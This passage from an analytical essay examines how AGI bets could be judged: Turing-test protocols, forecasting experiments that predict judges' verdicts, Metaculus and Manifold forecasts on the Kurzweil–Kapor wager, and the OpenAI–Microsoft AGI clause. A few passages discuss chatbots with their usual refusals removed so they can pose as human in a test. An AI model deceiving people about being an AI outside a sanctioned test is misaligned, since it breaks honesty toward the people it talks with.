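Asking candidates to say something taboo is less reliable in practice. A polite person may refuse to tell a cruel joke, and most people don't know how to make a chemical weapon, so the judge has to notice how each candidate refuses. In Jones and Bergen's study, the online workers tried this more often than the students did, yet they also mistook machines for people more often.

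A protocol could ban such requests. Wellyanto and colleagues used a similar rule when they tested their game with groups of three people who knew one another. They gave each group a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who tried to win with unrelated personal questions. But Turing let the interrogator ask anything, and a ban would also protect a machine whose refusals show that it can't talk like a person. Ruth and Owen could allow every question and let the machine's side enter a version without the usual refusals. The result would then depend less on whether a judge knew the trick, but they would no longer learn whether a chatbot on public sale could pass.

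## Can forecasters predict a judge's verdict?

If two sets of judges can reach opposite verdicts under the same rules, Ruth needs to know about the judges as well as AI. Critics of judges' discretion think this defeats the purpose of forecasting, because she may learn more about her chances from the judges' old blog posts than from the latest AI systems. Defenders reply that a good judge follows the evidence, so the best way to predict the verdict is to study the same evidence.

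Several groups have asked forecasters to predict other people's judgments of historical claims, films and software. None of these experiments was about AGI, so it also helps to compare forecasts of nearly the same AI milestone on sites that have different ways of deciding whether it has been reached.

### Ten claims about the Industrial Revolution

Some of the people behind the AI Forecasting Resolution Council ran an experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that British law was more favorable to industry than law on the continent. Another concerned French wages as a percentage of British wages.

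Van Nostrand first spent three minutes on each claim and estimated what she would think after much more research. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of work. They gave their predictions as probability distributions from 0% to 100%, so they could show how unsure they were.

The main group had 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments, some of them very skilled. They received a base sum plus a payment that depended on how far they beat the group's average forecast. The organizers later doubled the payments because the scoring had been too harsh. They also repeated the experiment with workers from Positly, an online platform, who earned about $15 an hour. The best three could get a $35 bonus.

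Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours judging them. While she worked, she could read the forecasters' sources and arguments but not their probabilities. Afterwards she saw everything, including the probabilities, and changed none of her verdicts.

The organizers used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes and gives a perfect forecast 0. The mailing-list group's average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The online workers scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates did about as badly.

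So the mailing-list group predicted her verdicts far better than she had. But much of the improvement may have come from caution. If her quick estimates were too confident, averaging two or three people's forecasts would have helped just by spreading the probability more widely. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each claim, which fits this explanation, but the first forecaster was often one of the best, so skill may also have contributed.

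The online workers didn't know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, which might suggest that forecasters need to know whose opinion they are predicting. But the workers also had less experience and put in less effort, so the experiment can't show how much knowing the judge mattered.

The judge also had access to the forecasters' sources. If she relied on a document that a forecaster had found, that forecaster helped to shape the verdict as well as predict it.

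When the value of people's time is included, the 19 forecasters' combined answer to a question cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand and provided about 73% as much information per dollar. A smaller group might have been better value, since the later forecasts added so little.

### Why a few verdicts can discipline many forecasts

The organizers hoped to save much more of the judge's time by adding claims she would probably never check. Suppose there are 100 claims and she judges eight, drawn at random after the forecasts are in. Forecasters don't know which eight will count, so they have a reason to be honest about all 100. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta compare this to an exam where students have to study every topic because any of them might come up.

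If q is the chance that she judges a claim, then

expected payment = q × expected payment if she judges it

Forecasters can't change q, the chance that Van Nostrand judges a claim, so their best forecast is the same whether q is large or small. But a small q gives them less reason to work hard. Suppose an hour of research would raise a forecaster's payment by $30 if Van Nostrand judges the claim. That hour is worth an average of $24 when she judges eight claims out of ten, but only $2.40 when she judges eight out of 100. To get the same effort on every claim, the organizers would have to pay ten times as much for each one she judges, so random sampling would save her time but wouldn't reduce the prize money.

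Van Nostrand judged 80% of the claims, so her experiment hardly tested this method.

A council could use it for a long list of AI questions, for example by ruling on ten out of 100. It would be much less useful to Ruth and Owen, who care about one question. If the council had a 10% chance of ruling on "AGI by 2030", they would probably just get their money back. They would have to bet $10,000 instead of $1,000 to have the same amount at stake on average.

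### Sixteen films

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, Sempere (2020) asked forecasters how many upvotes readers would give to small charitable projects. The forecasters had some success telling the better projects from the worse ones, but they were too optimistic. Upvotes are easy to count, and he chose them partly because he expected them to track a project's real impact, which is much harder to check.

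An experiment with real money went worse, as described in Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026). Kleros builds dispute-resolution systems on blockchains, and the judge was its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege. In March 2026, 113 people began trading on how he would rate 16 films if he watched them. A rating of 76 would mean that he liked a film more than 76% of the films he had rated. He watched five:

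| Film | Why he watched it | Market's estimate | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***12 Angry Men*** | Among the three highest estimates | 71 | 27 |
| ***Alien*** | Among the three highest estimates | 70 | 23 |
| ***Bacurau*** | Among the three highest estimates | 67 | 30 |
| ***Judge Dredd*** | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| ***Demolition Man*** | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market's average error was 32 points. Kleros points out that this beat the 38-point error of Criticker, a film-rating site, and concludes that traders had learned something about Lesaege's taste. But guessing 50 for every film would have given an average error of only 22 points. The market also ranked the five films in nearly the reverse of his order. By Kleros' measure, its ranking error was 2.4 places per film, the largest possible with five films. A random order would average 1.6.

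The way the films were chosen made the market look less accurate than it was. Three of the five were chosen because they had the highest of 16 rough estimates, and the highest estimates in such a group are likely to be too high. Only *Judge Dredd* was chosen at random, and one film is far too few to measure accuracy. Lesaege also thinks he is more likely to remember and rate films he enjoyed, which would mean that each new film was compared with unusually good ones.

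ChatGPT did best, with an average error of 19, when Lesaege used his own account, which had a record of his preferences and past ratings. Without that record, its error was about 42. Knowing the judge helped more than knowing what everyone else thought of the films, as critics of discretion would expect. Their objection is weaker when the judge is trying to establish a fact, since forecasters can look for the same fact.

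### How predictable is a jury?

Deep Funding divides money among software projects that the Ethereum blockchain depends on. It asks traders and AI models to predict how a jury would value each project, and the jury checks only some of the projects.

Jurors who disagree with one another are hard to predict. In an analysis of 611 verdicts by 51 jurors, kronosapiens (2025) looked at pairs of projects that exactly two jurors had compared. The two jurors agreed on which project was more valuable in 63% of 60 pairs when the projects were similar, and in 89% of 28 pairs when the projects were more varied. Jurors who took longer didn't seem to make better decisions.

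These agreement rates limit how well anyone could predict a single juror's answer. If each juror picks the more popular answer with probability a, two jurors agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For 63% agreement, a is about 0.75, so even a forecaster who knew the popular answer to every question would be wrong about a quarter of the time. With 89% agreement, she would be wrong about 6% of the time.

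A majority vote is more predictable than a single juror's verdict. If five independent jurors each had a 75% chance of choosing the popular answer, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. Ruth and Owen's case is probably more like the similar projects, because when a system is superb at some work and poor at other work, each juror has a reason to answer either way.

Jurors can also share a bias. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes a newer tool for the Deep Funding jury, the typical juror in the first trial rated one project five times as valuable as another, but the ratio that best reconciled all the verdicts was 1.8. A trader who knew the projects' true values would have lost money without allowing for this exaggeration.

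Yeung and Lesaege's group suggests hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends. Otherwise, traders who know that a juror tends to favor certain projects will include that bias in the price, which moves it further from the true value. Hiding the names of an AGI panel would similarly give traders less reason to read its members' blog posts. But if AI experts generally use a stricter definition of AGI than the public does, traders will still expect a strict verdict from any group of them.

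The newer jury tool makes verdicts easier to predict by showing jurors an AI's suggestions. Reviewers of the software that each project relies on start from a table that an AI has filled in, and the market's opening prices come from the same AI estimates. If the market and the reviewers later agree, that may be partly because both started with the same numbers.

### From one historian's book to a panel on AGI

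Van Nostrand's results are still encouraging for people who want a panel to rule on AGI. Skilled forecasters predicted her answers reasonably well without a list of fixed criteria, even though whether a legal system is "favorable" to industry is a vague question.

They had advantages that forecasters of an AGI panel would lack. Van Nostrand had published at least ten evaluations of books and papers, so anyone could study how she handled doubtful evidence. The historical evidence already existed, and forecasters could look up the same sources she could. An AGI panel in 2030 will examine systems that nobody can test today, and its members may never have ruled on AGI before.

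Van Nostrand could also answer with a probability, while a bet usually needs a yes or a no. Two forecasters who expect her to settle near 50% will both score well if she does. If they bet against each other on an AGI panel's verdict, one of them will lose the whole stake even if the panel is almost evenly divided.

Her answers hardly changed after she researched two of the claims for three more hours each and reread her notes on the others a week later. But over four years, a panelist could start using "AGI" differently.

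A good record of predicting a panel could also be misleading. The organizers gave the example of a crowd that predicts a venture capitalist's decisions by always answering "no investment". It might be right 99 times out of 100 and miss the one company that earns most of the money. If a panel votes every year on whether AGI exists, someone who always predicts "no" will have a perfect record until the panel first votes "yes".

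A panel could give forecasters better practice by ruling on imaginary systems before anyone bets. The organizers might describe 100 systems, ask forecasters to predict the verdict on each and have the panel judge ten of them, chosen at random. If the forecasters did badly, Ruth and Owen would know that they were mostly betting on the panel's taste.

### One wager, two forecasts

Forecasts of actual AI milestones provide a different kind of evidence. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager is the best case because several groups have forecast the same bet:

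| Question | What settles it | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wager, small Manifold market** | The Long Now Foundation's announcement | July 2025 | 60% |
| **Wager, Metaculus** | The wager's Turing test | Late October 2025 | 85% |
| **Long, informed, adversarial Turing test, Metaculus** | A published test that meets the terms | Late October 2025 | Median of 10 May 2029 |
| **Wager, two other Manifold markets** | The wager's Turing test | November 2025 | 52% and 55% |
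| **"AGI When?", Manifold** | Manifold's judgment | May 2026 | Average of 2046 |
| **Wager, main Manifold market** | The wager's Turing test | June 2026 | 54% |

The 85% comes from 525 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). The Manifold forecasts closest in time, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, were about 30 percentage points lower. One of those markets had the same title as the Metaculus question, so different terms probably explain little of the gap.

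The risk that nobody holds a proper test is the same on both sites, so it could explain the gap between their forecasts only if the two groups treat it differently. Suppose everyone sees an 85% chance that a machine could pass by the end of 2029. If Manifold's traders also see a 63% chance that such a machine will enter a session and win, their price should be about 54%. Metaculus forecasters who ignored that second step would answer 85%. Comments on Manifold show that some traders worry about this risk, but nobody has surveyed both groups.

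The small market had only 63 traders, which may explain its price, but the main one had 985 in June 2026 and still stood at 54%. Even a large market can stay wrong for a long time if traders have little incentive to correct it. Someone who believed the 85% forecast in November 2025 could have bought shares at 52% and expected to gain about 63%, but only after four years, or roughly 13% a year. Traders can often put their play money into bets that resolve sooner.

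The sites also combine opinions differently. Metaculus shows a median, which can hide a large group of doubters. If 60% of forecasters answer 85% and the others answer 20%, the median is 85% but the average is 59%. A market price depends on how much money each side is willing to bet.

Manifold's main market barely moved, from 52% in November 2025 to 54% in June 2026, although AI improved quickly in those months. If traders had mainly doubted that a machine could hold a convincing conversation, the price would probably have risen more. This fits with traders doubting the test instead, but they could also have expected the progress and already priced it in.

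### Two Turing tests on the same site

Comparing two questions on Metaculus removes the difference between sites. For Metaculus' long, informed, adversarial test, 175 forecasters give a median date of May 2029, which implies roughly a 55% chance of a pass before 2030. That is about 30 percentage points below the Metaculus forecast for the wager.

Both tests involve at least two hours of conversation, but the adversarial test is harder in one respect because its judges and human foils must be experts on the failings of AI. Its pass mark is much easier to reach, because at least half the judges only have to rate the machine above at least 20% of the foils. With three judges and five foils, a perfect imitator would pass about 93% of the time, compared with at most 56% in a single trial under the wager's rules.

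The bigger difference may be that Kurzweil and Kapor's rules provide for a final session in 2029, while no one has promised to stage the adversarial test. A forecaster who expects machines to be good enough by then could reasonably give the wager a much higher chance than the other test. Even so, 85% allows very little chance that the machine will refuse to lie, that there will be no committee, or that bad luck will decide the session. Some forecasters were probably answering the simpler question of whether AI would be capable of passing.

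### When an average moves by 15 years

Forecasts for "AGI When?", a question about the year in which a system capable of passing a high-quality Turing test exists, look far more pessimistic. The headline forecast was 2031 in April 2025, and Manifold showed 2034 a month later. On 7 March 2026 it was 2036 and 2038 at different times, and by May it had reached 2046.

The headline date is an average, so a small chance of a very late date can shift it a lot. When it stood at 2031, a trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2049, the last available answer, makes the average 1.9 years later, even if traders still think the same date is most likely.

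That can't explain the whole change. To move the average from 2036 to 2046 in this way, traders would have had to shift more than half of the total probability from 2030 to 2049. The median forecast on Metaculus' general AI question moved about two and a half years in the other direction. It was May 2033 in December 2025, according to Manifold, and November 2030 later in 2026, according to Metaculus.

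The 2046 headline is also hard to reconcile with the 54% price for the wager a month later. Manifold points traders to the wager for its testing criteria, so if a machine wins the bet by the end of 2029, "AGI When?" should resolve to 2029 or earlier. If traders give that a 54% chance, then even with all the remaining probability on 2049, the average is 0.54 × 2029 + 0.46 × 2049, or about 2038. An average of 2046 allows at most about a 15% chance of 2029 or earlier.

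Traders might have expected Manifold to demand a much harder test than the wager does, or, as one Manifold trader did, expected years to pass before anyone built a model willing to pose as human. But thin trading probably played a large part. Between April and May 2025, the headline forecast moved by three years while total trading grew by only about 10,000 units of play money, from 970,000 to 980,000, so a few determined traders could have caused the change.

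Sometimes the judge changes. The creator of several other AGI markets deleted their account, and someone asked traders in a comment on Manifold whether those markets should copy the result of "AGI When?". People who had tried to predict the creator's idea of AGI might then have had their bets judged by the company's.

Forecasting sites could separate some of these doubts by also asking whether the Long Now Foundation will hold a session before 2030 and, if so, whether a machine will pass. If forecasters answered 60% and 90%, the chance of a pass would be 54%. Answers of 90% and 60% would give the same result, but would reflect much more doubt about the machines and the judges.

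## Can a panel stay neutral when money depends on its verdict? The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

A forecaster can study a judge's taste, but money may give the judge a reason to ignore the evidence. Ruth and Owen have $1,000 each at stake, while a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, made billions of dollars depend on when OpenAI reached AGI. Between 2019 and 2026, the companies adopted several ways of deciding when that had happened, including a panel of independent experts, and then stopped tying payments to AGI.

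Supporters of panels can point out that businesses already let neutral arbitrators settle disputes over very large sums. Critics reply that AGI is a harder case because a company can look for experts whose definition suits it.

### OpenAI's board decides

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights.

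OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses almost the same definition but refers to a single "highly autonomous system" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*). Taken literally, that wording would have stopped OpenAI from meeting the definition by combining one model's skill at mathematics with another's skill at running a business.

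The rest of the definition leaves much open to dispute. Suppose desk work earns 60% of all wages but takes up 45% of working hours, and an AI outperforms people at 85% of desk work and 5% of other work. It then outperforms them at 53% of all work measured by wages (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05), but only 41% measured by hours. OpenAI could use wages to argue that this system is AGI, Microsoft could use hours to argue that it isn't, and both arguments would fit the contract's wording.

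*AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* reports that the original agreement let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of such powerful AI, which is the best argument for giving the decision to the board of an organization that began as a nonprofit. But the declaration would also free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, and the longer the board waited, the longer Microsoft would keep its access.

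OpenAI could benefit from this power without using it. If Microsoft saw a 10% chance of an early declaration that would cost it $50 billion, it should have been willing to concede up to $5 billion in other negotiations to remove the risk. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it because the company was so far behind on AI.

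### $100 billion in profits

In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and the caps added up to about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement, and The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

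This made some sense as a business term, since Microsoft wouldn't lose access until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay its investors everything they were entitled to. The threshold also favored Microsoft because it was far away. OpenAI expected about $4 billion in revenue for 2024, according to *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*. Even if all of that had been profit, reaching $100 billion at the same rate would have taken 25 years. OpenAI still had a reason to want an early finding of AGI, but such a finding would have been much harder to justify.

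Accountants can check how much profit a company has made, so the parties wouldn't have needed experts to argue about intelligence. But the reported wording requires only the "ability" to generate the profits. A company could therefore qualify even if it spent all its revenue on building new models, but somebody has to forecast what a system could earn. If a system made $10 billion in its first year, OpenAI could argue that it would make $100 billion within ten years, and Microsoft could argue that competitors would soon drive down the price.

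The threshold is also a poor measure of what most people mean by AGI. A company could earn $100 billion by showing advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot. If several rivals sold similar machines at cost, a company might never earn that much even with a machine that outperformed every professional.

It is unclear how this threshold fitted with the board's power to declare AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could make the decision until October 2025, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. If both reports are right, OpenAI may have been judging whether its own systems had met a financial test.

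### A panel to check OpenAI's declaration

By June 2025, Microsoft wanted to remove the clause or keep exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Jin. Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure as a more conventional company. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes reports that Microsoft was withholding that approval over the clause.

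The two sides reached a compromise in October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but Microsoft (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration. The new terms also reduced how much depended on the verdict:

| Right or obligation | When it would end | Who gained from an early end |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue** | When the panel verified AGI | OpenAI |
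| **Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods** | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first | OpenAI |
| **Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole hosting of OpenAI's API** | "Until" AGI | OpenAI and rival cloud companies |
| **Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI** | When OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft |
| **Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products** | After 2032, with or without AGI | Not affected by AGI |

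An API lets other companies' software use a model. The most important change for Microsoft, shown in the last row, was that it would keep its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Under the original deal, it could have lost access to the models its products depended on.

A lot of money still depended on the panel. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, the payments would be $6 billion, so a verdict one month earlier would save OpenAI about $500 million. Microsoft would lose somewhat less than that, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI and so had a claim to roughly 27 cents of every dollar OpenAI kept.

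The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the published terms didn't let it act until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI had the stronger financial reason to want an early verdict, so this limit mattered less. The companies also didn't say whether OpenAI could try again if the panel refused. If it could, each attempt would give it another chance of a false approval, much as extra sessions would help Kurzweil. The same experts would probably repeat their first answer, but a newly chosen panel might not.

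### Experts without names or rules

A panel could have come closer to the ordinary idea of AGI than a profit threshold does. Its members could have tested a system, talked to companies that used it and considered whether it could do a job without constant supervision. But nobody outside the companies could predict how the panel would judge a system. The announcement didn't give the panel's criteria, name its members, identify who would choose them or provide for an appeal.

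The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for this secrecy and argued that they had turned a scientific milestone into a bargaining chip. It also noted that Altman and Nadella had made clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, as another Decoder article pointed out, but two months later he agreed to a contract that depended on it.

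On the day of the October announcement, Altman described AGI as a process that was already under way and would take a number of years (*OpenAI has an AGI problem*). He thought aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than looking for a definition that would satisfy everyone. That may be a sensible way to run a research company, but a panel would still need a way to decide when the payments should stop. If AGI arrives gradually between 2026 and 2030, experts who agree about every system released in those years could still choose dates four years apart.

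In their later joint announcements, the companies never answered the complaint about secrecy. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They still didn't publish the definition, and it is unclear whether the 2019 version was the one in force.

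Amazon, one of the new partners, also had an interest in the verdict. It planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, still had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API, but only until AGI. Amazon runs a competing cloud service, so it could have gained from an early declaration. An expert who consulted for Amazon might therefore have had a conflict of interest, even with no connection to OpenAI or Microsoft.

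There is no public sign that the companies ever appointed the panel. They had no urgent need to, because OpenAI hadn't formally declared AGI. But if they waited for a declaration, each company would know which system the panel would judge and could look for experts who had already praised or dismissed it.

### How arbitrators are chosen

Ordinary commercial arbitration has standard ways to handle some of this. Companies can write the Arbitration Rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law into a contract before any dispute arises. When there are three arbitrators, each side appoints one, and those two choose a third to preside. If they can't agree within 30 days, an outside authority chooses, normally after sending both sides the same list of at least three candidates. Each side crosses out the names it objects to and ranks the rest.

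Kurzweil and Kapor's committee has a similar balance, but two of its members may openly take the bettors' sides. Under the UN rules, even an arbitrator picked by one side has to be impartial and independent. Candidates must disclose anything that could reasonably cast doubt on their impartiality or independence, and either side can challenge an arbitrator. The arbitrators must give reasons for their decision unless the parties agree otherwise.

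OpenAI and Microsoft could have used these procedures for their panel, and the unpublished contract may have included something like them. They would have worked best against financial conflicts, such as a candidate who owned Microsoft shares. A preference for a loose definition of AGI is harder to exclude. A professor with no financial interest who had argued for years that language models were already AGI would have suited OpenAI well. Microsoft could have crossed out the professor's name, but OpenAI could also have crossed out everyone with a strict definition. That might have left only people who had never published an opinion on AGI, and neither company could easily have predicted their verdict.

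If the contract's definition of AGI had specified which jobs counted, how to weigh them and how much human supervision was allowed, the experts' own ideas of AGI would have mattered less. They could have spent their time on questions of fact, such as whether the AI did those jobs better than people.

### Payments without AGI

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to an undisclosed total. The payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

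An early declaration of AGI would no longer save OpenAI any of these payments, and a late one would no longer earn Microsoft more. The April announcement didn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. It also didn't cover Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which a panel could have ended under the 2025 terms. The best confirmation came in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (quoted by Siegler). His remark is useful evidence that no other AGI condition remained.

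Both companies could have had good reasons for this change even if they trusted the panel. Suppose OpenAI would owe $6 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, and both sides saw a 50% chance that the panel would end the payments after two years. Microsoft could expect 0.5 × $24 billion + 0.5 × $12 billion, or $18 billion. If they capped the total at $18 billion instead, the expected amount would stay the same, but they wouldn't have to argue about AGI to settle it. Microsoft said the new agreement was meant to provide certainty and greater predictability. OpenAI also wanted to work with other cloud companies, which it could now do without waiting for AGI.

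The change is therefore weak evidence against expert panels. It would be stronger evidence if the panel had ruled for one company and then lost the other's trust, but the panel apparently never met. The companies may have doubted that it could be neutral, or may have wanted to settle the financial terms between them without it.

OpenAI and Microsoft cared about payments and access to technology, so they could replace AGI with dates and a limit on total payments. Ruth and Owen can't do the same, because AGI is what they are betting on.

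### Talking about AGI after the clause

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft would have wanted to know whether a remark like this counted as a declaration. If it did, the panel would have had to decide whether Astra's abilities amounted to AGI. OpenAI's examples of those abilities included laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and filling in a draft tax return. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors. The panel would have needed evidence of that, and a way to judge whether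 success at a set of tasks showed that Astra could do "most economically valuable work".

With the clause gone, Brockman could talk about AGI without defining it. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term, but that declaring it so flippantly still undercuts the real progress in AI and won't help with the growing backlash. Microsoft's payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI, but OpenAI can still gain customers and investors if people believe it has, so a panel ruling on the question today would face pressure from the company.
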